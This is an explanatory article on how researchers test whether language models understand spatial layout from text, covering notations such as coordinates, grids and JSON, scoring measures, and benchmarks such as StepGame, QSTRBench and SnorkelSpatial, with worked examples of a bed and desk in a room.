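# Testing whether language models understand spatial layout from text alone

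## What a layout test asks of a model that works in text

Spatial layout tests measure whether a language model can work out where things are from words, numbers or code alone. A layout is a set of objects with positions, sizes and orientations in a shared space, such as furniture in a room, boxes on a web page or holes in a metal plate. In some tests the model reads a layout and answers questions about it, and in others it writes one. Researchers use text partly to test spatial reasoning separately from vision, since a model that misjudges a photograph may have misread the picture. Text also matters in practice, because design software stores floor plans and mechanical parts as coordinates, and a model that helps with design often receives them as text.

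### Two senses of "text-only"

Strictly speaking, a text-only model is trained only on text and code. *Autoregressive Mosaics* (Nedungadi, Oehmcke and Lüdtke, 2026) tested eight such models on drawing, using a benchmark called AM-Bench. In a looser sense, "text-only" means that the test uses words and no pictures, however the model was trained. "Text-only input" is a more accurate name for this. *Can LLMs See Without Pixels?* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes rooms, streets and robot arms in words and puts the same questions to models with and without image training.

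The difference matters because most leading models now learn from images as well. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) showed that this training can affect answers even when no image is present. A model represents each piece of text as a long list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in space. Zhang and colleagues found the direction in that space along which text and images differ, and cancelled it while the models answered written questions. In Chameleon-7B, which learned from both, accuracy on a task about moves described in words fell by 27.6 percentage points, while accuracy on true-or-false logic rose by 5.6. The same change lowered accuracy by only 2.0 points in LLaMA-7B, a matched model without image training. In the Qwen family, the text-only models already depended on a comparable direction,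 and image training strengthened it.

Test scores are less consistent. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (Yang, Jian and colleagues, 2026) describes a series of turns and what comes into view after each, then asks what is in view at the end. *Mind the Gap Between Spatial Reasoning and Acting!* (Kaesberg, Yang and colleagues, 2026) sets puzzles in which a path across a grid must obey several rules. *Grid Spatial Understanding* (Sidhu and Hockenmaier, 2026) asks for directions and positions on coordinate grids. All the models in the table below received only text.

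| Source | Task | Text-only model | Counterpart with image training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | View after several turns | Qwen3-8B: 41.0% | Qwen3-VL-8B: 59.2% |
| Yang and colleagues | View after several turns | Qwen2.5-32B: 72.8% | Qwen2.5-VL-32B: 59.8% |
| Guo and colleagues | Mixed scenes | Qwen2.5-72B: 42.6% | Qwen2.5-VL-72B: 45.5% |
| Kaesberg and colleagues | Paths under rules | Qwen3-32B: 10.6% | Qwen3-VL-32B: 10.2% |
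| Sidhu and Hockenmaier | Position relative to a viewer | Qwen-32B: 34.0 out of 100 | QwenVL-32B: 68.0 out of 100 |
| Sidhu and Hockenmaier | Writing directions along fixed axes | Qwen-32B: 58% | QwenVL-32B: 12% |

Yang and colleagues conclude that image training generally helps, whereas Sidhu and Hockenmaier see no clear connection. Pairs of models with and without image training make poor experiments, because a developer who adds images usually changes other parts of the training too. Some of the gaps are also tiny. The one in the path puzzles is about two puzzles in 500. The intervention by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence for the models it covers, because it changes one thing inside one model. A tester who wants to know what text alone can teach therefore needs a text-only model, and these are now mostly small. The eight in AM-Bench have between 8 and 34 billion parameters, the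 adjustable numbers that training sets. A tester who wants to know whether a product can handle a written floor plan can use any model, whether or not it was trained on images.

### Three kinds of correctness

A room is 4 m wide and 3 m deep, on a plan with north at the top. The coordinates x and y are the distances in metres from the west and south walls. A bed occupies x from 0 to 2.0 and y from 1.4 to 3.0. A desk occupies x from 1.8 to 3.2 and y from 2.3 to 3.0. A model describes the room as follows: "Both stand against the north wall. The desk is to the right of the bed."

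Both sentences are true of the positions. The bed and the desk each reach the north wall at y = 3.0, and the desk's centre is at x = 2.5, while the bed's is at x = 1.0. The description therefore has **relational correctness**, meaning that the relations it states hold. This judgement depends on what the tester means by "right of". A tester who requires the whole desk to lie beyond the bed's right-hand edge would reject the second sentence, because the desk begins at x = 1.8 and the bed ends at x = 2.0. The judgement also depends on the frame of reference, which is the axes and viewpoint used to judge directions. For a person standing at the north wall and facing into the room, the desk is to the left of the bed.

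**Metric correctness** means that distances, areas, angles and positions are right within a stated tolerance. The two centres are 1.5 m apart in x and 0.45 m apart in y, so the distance between them is √(1.5² + 0.45²), or about 1.57 m. With a tolerance of 2%, an answer of 1.55 m passes and 1.5 m fails. A model could correctly give this distance, the bed's area (3.2 m²) and the desk's area (0.98 m²) and still fail to detect that anything is wrong with the room.

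The layout is nevertheless impossible because the bed and desk overlap. In x, the overlap runs from the larger of the two left edges, 1.8, to the smaller of the two right edges, 2.0. In y, it runs from 2.3 to 3.0. The overlapping area is therefore 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.14 m². The layout fails on **constraint satisfaction**, which means obeying all the rules at once, such as no overlap, everything inside the room and enough clearance.

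Sliding the desk 0.2 m east removes the overlap. But if the occupant also wants a 0.6 m gap beside the bed, and the bed stays in its corner and the desk against the north wall, the desk can only go from x = 2.6 to 4.0. If the gap must be 0.7 m, no position works. The rules are easy to meet separately but hard to meet together. Kaesberg and colleagues found the same in their puzzles, where a standard route-finding program that ignored the rules reached the exit every time but solved only 6.4% of the puzzles. The best model they tested in April 2026, GPT-OSS 120B, solved 16.0%, and people solved 98.0%.

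### One room in five notations

The same room can reach a model in several written forms. Sentences are the most familiar:

> The room is 4 m wide and 3 m deep. The bed stands in the north-west corner. The desk stands against the north wall, to the right of the bed.

Coordinates give the edges of each object:

```
room  x 0 to 4.0    y 0 to 3.0
bed   x 0 to 2.0    y 1.4 to 3.0
desk  x 1.8 to 3.2  y 2.3 to 3.0
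```

A character grid is a picture made of letters. Here each cell is half a metre square and shows whatever covers its centre:

```
B B B B D D . .
B B B B . . . .
B B B B . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
. . . . . . . .
```

JSON, a common file format for labelled data, can list the corners of each shape:

```
{"room": [[0,0],[4,0],[4,3],[0,3]],
 "bed":  [[0,1.4],[2,1.4],[2,3],[0,3]],
 "desk": [[1.8,2.3],[3.2,2.3],[3.2,3],[1.8,3]]}
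```

Drawing code consists of commands that produce a picture, in this case with a starting corner, a width, a height and a colour:

```
rect(0, 1.4, 2.0, 1.6, "blue")
rect(1.8, 2.3, 1.4, 0.7, "red")
```

Sentences make a single relation easy to find, but they leave exact positions open. Many rooms fit the description above, including some usable ones, so no reader could detect the overlap from it. Relations spread across a long description are also hard to combine. In *Spatial Reasoning via Modality Switching Between Language and Symbolic Representations*, Rajpal, Premsri and Kordjamshidi (2026) rewrote short stories about the relative positions of letters in other notations. With sentences, GPT-5.1 answered 99% of questions correctly when one relation was enough and 58% when it had to combine ten. With a full grid, the figures were 92% and 83%. Across all lengths, it averaged 74.3% on sentences,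 87.0% on coordinates and 87.8% on grids. Its lowest average, 64.5%, was on bare lists of relations without positions.

Those gains come from more than the notation, because a program had already combined the relations into coordinates or a grid before the model saw the question. Mistakes in extracting the relations also carried over into the grids, which may explain the lower score on the easiest questions.

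The reader has to calculate the overlap from either coordinates or JSON polygons. Polygons can describe L-shaped rooms and rotated furniture, but they require more arithmetic. The syntax seems to matter little. When Rodionov, Eldesokey and colleagues (2026) replaced JSON with XML, another labelled format, in *FloorplanQA*, accuracy changed by no more than three points.

The character grid doesn't show the overlap, because the strip is only 0.2 m wide and covers no cell's centre, so the room appears to work. Cells of 0.2 m would reveal the clash, but the grid would need 300 of them. Larger grids are also harder for models to read. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, Bai, Cohen and colleagues (2025) asked which quarter of a grid held an X, and the accuracy of GPT-4o, now an old model, fell from 80% on the smallest grids to 22% on the largest.

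Tokens, the chunks into which a model's input is divided, cause part of the difficulty. Hou, Hu and Zhang (2026) point out in *SubTokenTest* that one token can hold several neighbouring cells, which obscures their rows and columns. Bai and colleagues, however, got better results when they removed the spaces between symbols, which packed more cells into each token. Both findings may be correct, since Bai and colleagues asked only which quarter of the grid an object was in, and that takes only a rough position. Drawing a grid is even harder than reading one. In *Learning to Draw ASCII Improves Spatial Reasoning in Language Models*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4.1 scored 72.5% when describing grids in words but 53.6% when drawing them from descriptions, which requires every object to fit every stated relation.

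A tester can run drawing code and look at the picture, but the picture can hide mistakes. If two pieces of furniture overlap, the one drawn second covers part of the first, and the result may look like an ordinary plan with a slightly narrower bed. Many drawing formats measure y downwards from the top, so a model that measures it upwards draws the room upside down. Familiarity with the format also affects the results. All eight models in AM-Bench composed better pictures in SVG, a common web format, than in drawing commands invented for the test.

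### Terms used in scoring

**Ground truth** is the answer that the tester treats as right. For questions about the bed and desk, it comes from arithmetic on the coordinates. A **verifier** is a program that does this arithmetic and decides whether an answer or layout is correct. It is especially useful when the model produces the layout, because many arrangements may be acceptable and the program can check each one against the rules rather than against a single reference solution.

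A verifier can accept wrong answers if its error tolerance is too loose. The free floor in the example measures 12 − (3.2 + 0.98 − 0.14) = 7.96 m². A model that subtracts both areas in full, counting the overlap twice, gets 7.82 m², which is 1.8% too low. FloorplanQA allows a 5% error on this kind of question, so the answer would pass despite a mistake that Rodionov and colleagues found repeatedly.

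**Intersection over union (IoU)** measures how well two shapes match, on a scale from 0 to 1, by dividing the area they share by the area they cover together. Suppose the desk is 0.7 m deep and should stand at x = 2.0 to 3.4, but the model puts it at 1.8 to 3.2. The two positions share 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 m² and together cover 1.6 × 0.7 = 1.12 m², which gives an IoU of 0.75. AM-Bench's pass mark is 0.6, so the misplaced desk would pass even though it collides with the bed.

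**Chance level** is the score a model would get by guessing. On Guo and colleagues' questions, chance is 27.3%, while people score 74.4% and the best model they tested, Gemini 3 Flash, scores 59.5%. On yes-or-no questions, chance is 50% only if the two answers are equally common. In the path puzzles, random moves succeed 2.4% of the time, so Qwen3-32B's score of 10.6% is poor but more than four times chance.

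A **reasoning model** is one trained to write a long chain of working before it answers. The working often helps a great deal. Qwen3-32B solved only 2.2% of the path puzzles without it. On Yang and colleagues' turning task, Qwen3-VL-32B's score rose from 70.0% to 96.6% with working, but Qwen3-32B's fell from 56.2% to 39.3% on the longest sequences. Yang and colleagues had capped the working at 1,024 tokens, which may have cut it short. Hou and colleagues found that reasoning models spelled out grids cell by cell, sometimes using hundreds of times as many tokens as ordinary models.

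### The tester's choices

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks and examined how each benchmark's designers chose a task to measure an ability, scored it, and drew a claim from the score. A layout test involves the same decisions.

The tester has to choose what to ask, then which notation to use. A question about left and right tests relations, a question about free floor tests measurement, and a request to furnish the room tests whether the model can satisfy all the rules together. If a model fails on a character grid, the tester cannot tell weak spatial reasoning from trouble with tokens without also presenting the same scene in another form. Bean and colleagues recommend testing format demands like this one separately.

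Scoring requires a definition of each relation, a tolerance for each measurement and a list of rules for each layout. It also requires a way to account for chance, but only 16.0% of the benchmarks in the review used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

The last choice is what conclusion the score is meant to support. Spatial ability is a construct, the social scientists' term for a quantity that nobody can measure directly, as *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains. Scores on different tests of spatial ability should correlate more closely with one another than with scores on, say, a history quiz. If they do not, a high score may reflect general skill at tests.

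Any conclusion also applies only to a particular model at a particular date. When Sidhu and Hockenmaier asked for directions from the viewpoint of someone moving through a grid, GPT-4o got 67% right and the much newer Gemini 3 Pro got all of them right. Gemini still made errors on problems that combined navigation, shape recognition and relative position. Someone who wants to claim that a model can furnish a bedroom needs to test it on furnishing bedrooms, using a verifier that rejects layouts where furniture overlaps, such as a desk partly inside a bed.

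## Testing relations stated in sentences

The simplest layout tests give a model a few sentences and ask for a relation that none of them states. A program places objects at coordinates and writes sentences for some of the relations between them. It then asks about a relation it left out and works out the right answer from the coordinates. If the wardrobe is to the left of the bed and the bed is to the left of the desk, a model should work out that the wardrobe is to the left of the desk. Logicians call this composition. The usual measure of difficulty is the number of steps, which is the number of stated relations the model has to combine.

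### From bAbI to StepGame

Weston and colleagues put two such tests into bAbI, a set of 20 short reading tasks from 2015. Task 17 describes three coloured shapes in two sentences, using only left, right, above and below, and asks yes-or-no questions about the pair that neither sentence links. Task 19 asks for a route. In an example from Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), *Reframing Spatial Reasoning Evaluation in Language Models*, the bathroom is north of the bedroom and the bedroom is north of the hallway, so the way from the bathroom to the hallway is "south, south". Three other sentences, about a garden, an office and a kitchen, are distractors.

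Mirzaee, Rajaby Faghihi and colleagues (2021) used richer scenes in *SPARTQA*, with three blocks that each hold several shapes. The relations include near, far, touching and containing as well as directions. The computer-generated stories average nine sentences. Yes-or-no questions also have a third answer, "do not know". For example, if a blue circle is above a triangle and a square is to the left of the triangle, a model has to recognise that the square may or may not be to the left of the circle. An expert answered 92% of a sample of the human-written questions correctly. Some of the difficulty comes from the language, however. Li and colleagues object that names like "medium orange apple number two", in SPARTQA's successor SpaRTUN, test a reader's ability to keep track of objects more than the ability to place them.

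In *StepGame*, Shi, Zhang and Lipani (2022) reported a more serious problem with bAbI. They found that 23.2% of the test items in task 17 also appeared in the training set, as did 80.2% of those in task 19 once they set the decoys aside. A network could therefore do well by memorizing answers. Five existing networks all scored above 97% on task 17, but the same designs scored between 23% and 70% on one-step questions in StepGame, the benchmark Shi and colleagues built to replace bAbI.

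A StepGame story is a chain of letters linked by up to ten relations, which can point in any of eight directions. The generator picks two letters to ask about and shuffles the sentences. Crowdworkers supplied the wording, so "below" may appear as a six o'clock position. Shi and colleagues added three kinds of distracting sentence to the test stories: side branches off the chain, disconnected chains, and extra relations that offer another route to the answer. No item with two or more relations appeared in both the training and test sets.

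Li, Hogg and Cohn (2024), in *Advancing Spatial Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found mistakes in 14 of StepGame's 214 sentence templates. Some reversed the relation, so that a letter meant to be on the right appeared on the left. The answer key followed the intended relation, so a model could be marked wrong for reading the sentence correctly. About 7.6% of one-relation stories contained a faulty sentence, compared with 54.3% of ten-relation stories. This is close to the 55% expected if errors occur independently in each sentence, 1 − (1 − 0.076)¹⁰. With distracting sentences, the share rose to 74.2%. Part of the drop in accuracy on long stories in earlier studies therefore came from mismatches between the stories and the answer key.

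The step counts are misleading too. Cohn and Blackwell (2026) note in *QSTRBench* that a ten-relation story needs at most ten steps and often fewer, because the question can be about any two letters on the chain. If every pair of the 11 letters is equally likely, the average distance between them is four steps, and only one question in 55 needs all ten. A later dataset, DecompSR, corrects some of these problems and extends the chains to 100 steps. Every model tested on it became less accurate as the chains grew.

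The table below gives StepGame scores by date, with a recent score on similar stories in the last row. The rows aren't strictly comparable, because the stories and prompts differ. Guessing among StepGame's nine possible answers would score 11%.

| System | Stories | One relation | Five relations | Ten relations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best network in Shi and colleagues, 2022 | Original, with distractors | 86% | 31% | 21% |
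| GPT-4, January 2024, answer only | Corrected, no distractors | 100% | 40% | 25% |
| GPT-4, January 2024, writing out coordinates | Corrected, no distractors | – | 85% | 65% |
| GPT-4, January 2024, finding the chain first | Corrected, no distractors | – | 90% | 95% |
| GPT-5.1, in Rajpal and colleagues, 2026 | Similar stories about letters | 99% | – | 58% |

The GPT-4 scores come from only 20 questions per length, so 95% means 19 right answers, but the jump from 25% to 95% is too large to be chance. In the best condition, GPT-4 first searched the shuffled sentences for a chain connecting the two letters, then worked out a coordinate for each letter in turn. It could do the arithmetic once it had the chain, so the difficulty was in finding the chain. StepGame therefore tests searching through sentences at least as much as spatial reasoning. Training models on character grids, a different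 notation, also raises their StepGame scores.

### The grid behind the answer

A short StepGame item shows what else the score depends on:

> A is to the upper right of B. B is to the right of C. C is below D. Where is A relative to D?

In StepGame, every relation is one move on a grid. "Right" means a move of (1, 0), "below" means (0, −1) and "upper right" means (1, 1). Starting from D, the moves to C, B and A add up to (0, −1) + (1, 0) + (1, 1) = (2, 0). A is two cells to the right of D and at the same height, so the expected answer is "right".

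```
D . A
C B .
```

The sentences don't give the length of any move. Suppose C is directly below D and B is directly to the right of C. If A is *a* metres higher than B, and D is *d* metres higher than C, then A's height relative to D is *a* − *d* metres. A is to the upper right of D if *a* = 3 and *d* = 1, but to the lower right if *a* = 1 and *d* = 3. "Right" is the exact answer only when *a* and *d* are equal. In ordinary English, "below" can also mean just "lower than", so C could be well to one side of D, and even the left–right relation is open.

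The unit-step rule turns a question with several possible answers into one with a single answer. A model can learn the rule from worked examples in the prompt, but a model that reads the story literally and replies that the height is unknown is marked wrong. bAbI relies on the same assumption. One story in task 17 places a red square below a blue square and to the left of a pink rectangle, and the question is whether the blue square is below the rectangle. The expected answer is "no", although the sentences don't give the relative heights of the blue square and the rectangle.

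Li and colleagues built RoomSpace to avoid this. They described furniture arrangements from simulated 3D rooms in sentences, some from above and some from the viewpoint of a person at the door. A logic program counts a model's answer as correct if it can hold together with all the relations in the story. In the example above with free distances, this rule would accept "upper right", "right" and "lower right" and reject "left". GPT-4 was the strongest model in their 2024 tests, but its accuracy fell as the number of steps grew, and all the models did better when the story stated more of the relations.

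Scoring answers by their consistency with the story is fairer than scoring them against a hidden grid, but it is less strict. When three of nine answers are acceptable, guessing succeeds a third of the time instead of a ninth. A model's answers can also contradict each other without penalty. One answer could place A to the upper right of D, while the answer to a separate question places D to the upper left of A. Each answer fits the story, but no layout fits both. A stricter scorer would check the second answer against both the story and the first answer, or require the model to list every relation that the story allows.

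### Composition as a complete table

QSTRBench uses the stricter test, in which a model must give every possible relation. It draws on qualitative calculi. Each calculus has a list of basic everyday relations, exactly one of which holds between any two objects, and rules for combining them. The best-known spatial example, the Region Connection Calculus with eight relations (RCC-8), describes contact and containment but not distance or direction.

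| Relation | Meaning | Example on a floor plan |
|---|---|---|
| DC (disconnected) | The regions don't touch | A bed and a desk on opposite sides of the room |
| EC (externally connected) | They touch but share no area | A bedside table pushed up against the bed |
| PO (partially overlapping) | They share some area, and each extends beyond the other | A desk that is partly inside the bed |
| TPP (tangential proper part) | One is inside the other and touches its edge | A bed against the wall, relative to the room |
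| NTPP (non-tangential proper part) | One is inside the other and doesn't touch its edge | A rug in the middle of the room, relative to the room |
| TPPi | The converse of TPP | The room, relative to the bed |
| NTPPi | The converse of NTPP | The room, relative to the rug |
| EQ (equal) | They cover the same area | A mattress and a bed base of the same size |

The converse of a relation describes the same pair in the opposite order. If furniture must not overlap, every pair of pieces has to be either disconnected (DC) or touching without overlapping (EC).

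Composition is harder. Suppose a stain lies well inside a rug (NTPP), and the rug partly overlaps the area of the bed (PO). The stain could be clear of the bed (DC), touch its edge from outside (EC), be partly under it (PO), or be wholly under it, either touching the edge (TPP) or not (NTPP). The other three relations are impossible because they would put the whole bed inside the rug. A composition table lists the possible relations for each pair of given relations, so the table for RCC-8 has 8 × 8 = 64 entries.

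Cohn and Blackwell tested 32 models on every entry in the composition tables of nine calculi, six spatial and three temporal. They also asked for converses and for conceptual neighbours, the relations that can come next as two objects move or change shape. There were 1,806 questions in all. A correct answer had to name every possible relation and no others, so a random guess on an RCC-8 composition had a 1 in 255 chance of being right.

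GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, did best, scoring 92% at high reasoning effort. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from almost two years earlier, scored 6%. GPT-5 scored 90%, but its successor GPT-5.1 scored only 22%, apparently because it adjusts the length of its reasoning automatically. It wrote an average of 24 tokens per question, compared with 4,149 for GPT-5. This automatic adjustment may also explain GPT-5.1's low score on Rajpal and colleagues' ten-relation stories, so that score is weak evidence of what other models of its time could do.

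Most models found converses the easiest questions and conceptual neighbours the hardest. For example, GPT-5.2 failed in all three runs to name EQ as a neighbour of PO, although two overlapping shapes of the same size can slide until they coincide. On compositions, most models left out relations that were possible, but five of the six best models instead included relations that were impossible.

RCC-22 was the hardest calculus. It extends RCC-8 to shapes with hollows, so it can distinguish a chair in the recess of an L-shaped desk from a chair on the far side of the room. Grok 4 scored highest, with 415 of 528 questions right (79%). GPT-5.2 was close behind, but it answered only 67% of the questions correctly every time across three runs. It consistently failed on a group of compositions in which *x* and *y* are clear of each other's hollows and *z* lies partly or wholly in the hollow of *y*.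 Cohn and Blackwell point out that the literature on RCC-22 is small, so models may have had less to learn from. The low scores could therefore reflect either unfamiliarity with the calculus or difficulty with the geometry of concave shapes.

To separate memory from reasoning, they replaced the relations' names with invented words. A program made up seven-letter words from letter patterns in *Pride and Prejudice* and discarded any that were too close to real English. The prompt still defined each relation but no longer named the calculus. Because of the cost, they ran this experiment only on OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model from December 2024. The invented words made little difference overall, and on RCC-22 they gave the best results of any wording.

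With no definitions of the RCC-8 relations in the prompt, o1 still scored 81%, so it had clearly memorized a good deal about the calculus. When Cohn and Blackwell swapped the names, so that "EQ" had the definition of EC and so on, it scored 80%. A model that relied only on memorized definitions would have failed this test. But when they used invented names and replaced the definitions with small diagrams made of characters, accuracy fell to 53%. This suggests o1 could apply relations that the prompt defined in words, but was much worse at inferring them from diagrams.

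Ordinary software answers all of these questions correctly once it has the relations as symbols. The same holds for StepGame, where a logic program with hand-written sentence patterns solved every corrected item that Li and colleagues gave it. When OpenAI's text-davinci-003, a GPT-3 model, translated the sentences instead, the system made two errors in 1,000 stories. A designer who needs reliable composition could therefore use a language model to translate the sentences and a program to draw the inferences. Longer descriptions are harder to translate without error. A translator that gets 99% of sentences right will translate a ten-sentence description perfectly about 90% of the time, but a 100-sentence description only 37% of the time.

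### Compass directions in everyday scenes

Cohn and Blackwell (2025), in *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Reason about Cardinal Directions*, used small scenes rather than questions about *x* and *y*, which leave out most of what makes a real description hard to follow. For example, someone on the east shore of a lake has the lake to the west, but someone on the east shore of an island has the sea to the east. They generated 5,760 questions from six templates for such scenes, varying the compass directions, the person (I, you, she and so on) and the way of travelling, from walking to unicycling.

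They tested 28 models. The best, o1, got 92% right, where guessing would get 12.5%. In their study a year earlier, the top score was 60%, by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Most models did worse on directions such as south-west than on the four main ones, perhaps because south-west combines two directions. Scores also varied with who was travelling and how, neither of which affects the answer. For example, GPT-3.5 Turbo was less accurate when the traveller was "she" than when the traveller was "he". Such details wouldn't change the answers of a model that had worked out the geometry, so varying them is an easy and useful control for any test of relations.

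The one template about a road was by far the hardest. The highest score on its questions was o1's 55%. GPT-4.5 got all of them wrong, though it made no mistakes on the other five templates. Cohn and Blackwell found this odd enough to suspect that the model had seen the benchmark in training. They also concede that the road question could have been better worded. By May 2026, GPT-5.2, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were answering all 99 compass questions in QSTRBench correctly, but those questions are abstract and don't describe a shore or traveller.

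### Frames of reference and habits of language

Descriptions of rooms mix several frames of reference. Pan, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build World Models From Text?*, distinguish three. A cup's position can be described relative to the viewer ("to my left"), to compass directions ("to the north"), or to the way another object faces ("in front of the toaster").

Models do better when a description uses fixed directions, such as north, than when it uses the viewpoint of an observer or an object. In *SpatialText*, Jiang, Qin and Li (2026) had people describe photographs of rooms using different frames of reference and wrote 485 questions about the descriptions. DeepSeek-V3.2, the largest model they tested, got 88.7% right with fixed directions, 58.7% with a viewpoint, and 76.4% with a mix of the two.

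Only 46 questions used the observer's or object's viewpoint, so the 58.7% could easily be ten points too high or too low. The mix of questions also differed between the frames, and the gap is wider when only questions about where objects stood are compared. On those, DeepSeek-V3.2 got 50 of 56 right with fixed directions and 12 of 28 with viewpoint-based ones. It scored about 93% on simple fact-finding in both frames, so it had no general trouble reading the viewpoint-based descriptions. None of the 46 questions tested whether models can change perspective, so they don't support Jiang and colleagues' conclusion that models fail when they have to do so. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 92.6% on the perspective questions that used fixed directions.

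The errors suggest that models sometimes rely on word associations. Jiang and colleagues describe a person lying face up with their head to the north. The person's left hand points east, as it would if they stood facing south and then lay straight back. The models tended to answer "west", which Jiang and colleagues attribute to the frequent pairing of "left" with "west", as on a map. Overlooking the person's posture would explain the answer equally well, because "west" would be correct if the person were lying face down. Asking the same question with the head to the east would distinguish the two explanations. The right answer would then be south, but a model that overlooked the posture would say north, and a model that pairs "left" with "west" would still say west.

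Jiang and colleagues' results don't support their further argument that models become overwhelmed when a story states all the relations needed to determine the layout. In their computer-generated scenes, the seven smaller models scored higher with incomplete information in six of 14 comparisons and lower in the other eight. In RoomSpace, more complete descriptions helped.

Changing the language is another way to expose habits that look like spatial reasoning. Pan and colleagues wrote questions about 100 simulated homes in eight languages and gave them to 13 models. On a yes-or-no question about rotation, Qwen2.5-7B scored 90% in English but between 0% and 3% in most of the other languages. If the model had worked out the rotation, some of its accuracy should have carried over. These low scores are also too low for random guessing, which suggests that the model gave a fixed reply or answered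 in a form that the scoring program didn't accept. Either way, the 90% is weak evidence that the model understood rotation.

Language coverage affects the easier questions as well. Averaged over nine models and all question types, scores were about 25 points lower in Arabic than in English and 20 points lower in Thai. A poor result on a floor plan described in Thai may therefore be due more to weak Thai than to weak spatial understanding.

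Converting between frames was hard even in English. When the models had to turn a viewer's direction into a compass direction without showing any working, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 56.2% and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.1%. Asking DeepSeek-V4-Flash to reason step by step raised its average across all the viewpoint questions from 10.2% to 42.7%, but the same instruction lowered GPT-4o's average by 4.4 points. Pan and colleagues also gave a sample of questions to at least three native speakers of each language, who could not take notes. Skipped questions counted as wrong, and the participants scored 0% on the viewpoint questions in all eight languages.

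## Testing moves, rotations and changes of viewpoint

Most of the scenes in the tests above don't change. A harder kind of test describes a starting layout, then a series of moves and turns, and asks where something is at the end. If the text says "the wardrobe is to the left of the bed" and someone then moves the bed, that sentence may no longer be true, and the bed's new position won't appear in the text unless the model writes it down.

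Mistakes also build up over a long series of moves, as they do when a model translates a long description. If a model is 99% accurate on each move, and its mistakes are independent and never cancel out, it will finish 200 moves correctly only 13% of the time. Testers can make the task harder by adding moves or enlarging the grid.

### Following moves on a board

A clear example is *SnorkelSpatial*, a benchmark that the data company Snorkel AI introduced in October 2025. It places a few particles on a square board. The particles and the board can each move one step forward, backward, left or right, relative to the way they face, and can turn anticlockwise by multiples of 90 degrees. When the board moves or turns, it carries the particles with it. A particle that crosses the edge of the board reappears on the opposite side.

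In the published sample, the board is five units wide, with its centre at (2.5, 2.5). Particle P1 starts at (1.5, 2.5) facing south, and P2 starts at (4.5, 2.5) facing east. Four actions follow:

| Action | P1's position | P1 faces |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (1.5, 2.5) | South |
| Turn P2 by 90° | (1.5, 2.5) | South |
| Move P1 backward one unit | (1.5, 3.5) | South |
| Turn P2 by 0° | (1.5, 3.5) | South |
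| Turn the board by 180° | (3.5, 1.5) | North |

P1 faces south, so moving backward takes it north and raises its second coordinate from 2.5 to 3.5. Rotating the board 180° about its centre then moves any point (*x*, *y*) to (5 − *x*, 5 − *y*), which puts P1 at (3.5, 1.5), facing north. The sample question asks only for this direction, so a model can answer "north" correctly even if it gets P1's position wrong. Other questions ask for a position, a numbered tile, or a location or direction relative to something else.

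The full test has 330 questions, with larger boards and 10 to 200 actions. GPT-4.1 (April 2025) answered 14.55% correctly, and GPT-5 (August 2025) answered 73.94%. GPT-5.4 (2026) scored 99%, or about three mistakes. Snorkel AI has since archived the benchmark.

The lowest scores on the leaderboard are harder to interpret. Of the 33 models, 19 scored between 11.8% and 15.5%. Two of the five kinds of question ask for a direction, so if all five kinds are equally common, guessing among four directions on those two would earn 10% overall. Some of these models may have failed for reasons unrelated to spatial reasoning. For example, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 14.9%, while the older o3-mini scored 37.9%. Snorkel AI marks a question wrong if ten attempts produce no valid answer, so trouble with the answer format could explain part of the gap.

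GPT-5.4's 99% average shows that it can keep an exact record through long lists of explicit instructions. But the test can no longer separate the strongest models, and the average doesn't show whether the last few mistakes came from the longest lists. The score is also weak evidence of whether a model could furnish a room, because every turn in the test is a right angle, every move is one unit, and the particles have no size. Someone turning a real bed has to check whether it still fits beside the wall, and has no list of moves to follow.

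### Adding steps and enlarging the map

Researchers tested this ability well before reasoning models existed. In *Evaluating Spatial Understanding of Large Language Models* (2023), Yamada, Bao and colleagues asked models to recognise when a walk returns to a place already visited. For example, a walker starts at an apple, goes up to a banana, right to an orange and down to a grape. One step left then brings the walker back to the apple.

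The table shows GPT-4's accuracy on eight-step walks when it had to answer without showing its working. Guessing among the objects on the path would score 12.5%. The human figures come from 18 people.

| Map | GPT-4, March 2023 version | People |
|---|---|---|
| Square grid | 69% | 90% |
| Ring of 12 places | 22% | 78% |
| Triangular grid | 20% | 58% |
| Hexagonal grid | 5% | 41% |

GPT-4 did best on square grids, possibly because its training data contained many tables and city streets. Turning the square grid by 45 degrees made little difference (66%), so the model's success didn't depend on the usual four directions. Yamada and colleagues also tried family trees, which have relations such as "cousin" but no directions. GPT-4 did worse on these than on square grids but better than on rings.

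GPT-4's mistakes suggest it had picked up part of the two-dimensional structure. In one version, the prompt listed a three-by-three grid row by row before the walk began. When GPT-4 named the wrong object, it often chose one three or six places away in the list, meaning one or two rows directly above or below the right answer. A model that treated the grid as a plain list would have confused objects next to each other in the text. GPT-4's mistakes on hexagonal grids showed no such pattern, and it often named the first object on the path.

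Yamada and colleagues analysed 6,100 of GPT-4's answers to see what made a question hard. Each extra step reduced the odds of a right answer by about 29%, but the size of the map made no measurable difference.

By contrast, Bai and colleagues, whose test of finding an X on a character grid appeared earlier, found that models did worse on larger grids. In their other tasks, models had to reflect the X across the middle of the grid, find the nearest and farthest letters, search for words, or slide the X until it hit a wall. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, got 88% of single slides right on the five smallest grids and 20% on the five largest, even when allowed 16,000 tokens for working. With six slides in a row, its scores were 32% and 4%. Across all tasks and models, accuracy fell by an average of 42.7 percentage points between the smallest and largest grids. Bai and colleagues ran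 each setting only ten times, but a fall this large and consistent is unlikely to be due to chance.

The two results are compatible because the models received the maps in different forms. Yamada and colleagues described each walk in words and mentioned only the places along it, so a larger map didn't make the text longer, whereas a larger character grid has more cells to count. In the reflection task, Claude's score fell from 70% to zero because it misread the grid. It always gave the correct mirror image of the position it had identified for the X. On the nearest-and-farthest task, however, about half of the mistakes were calculation errors.

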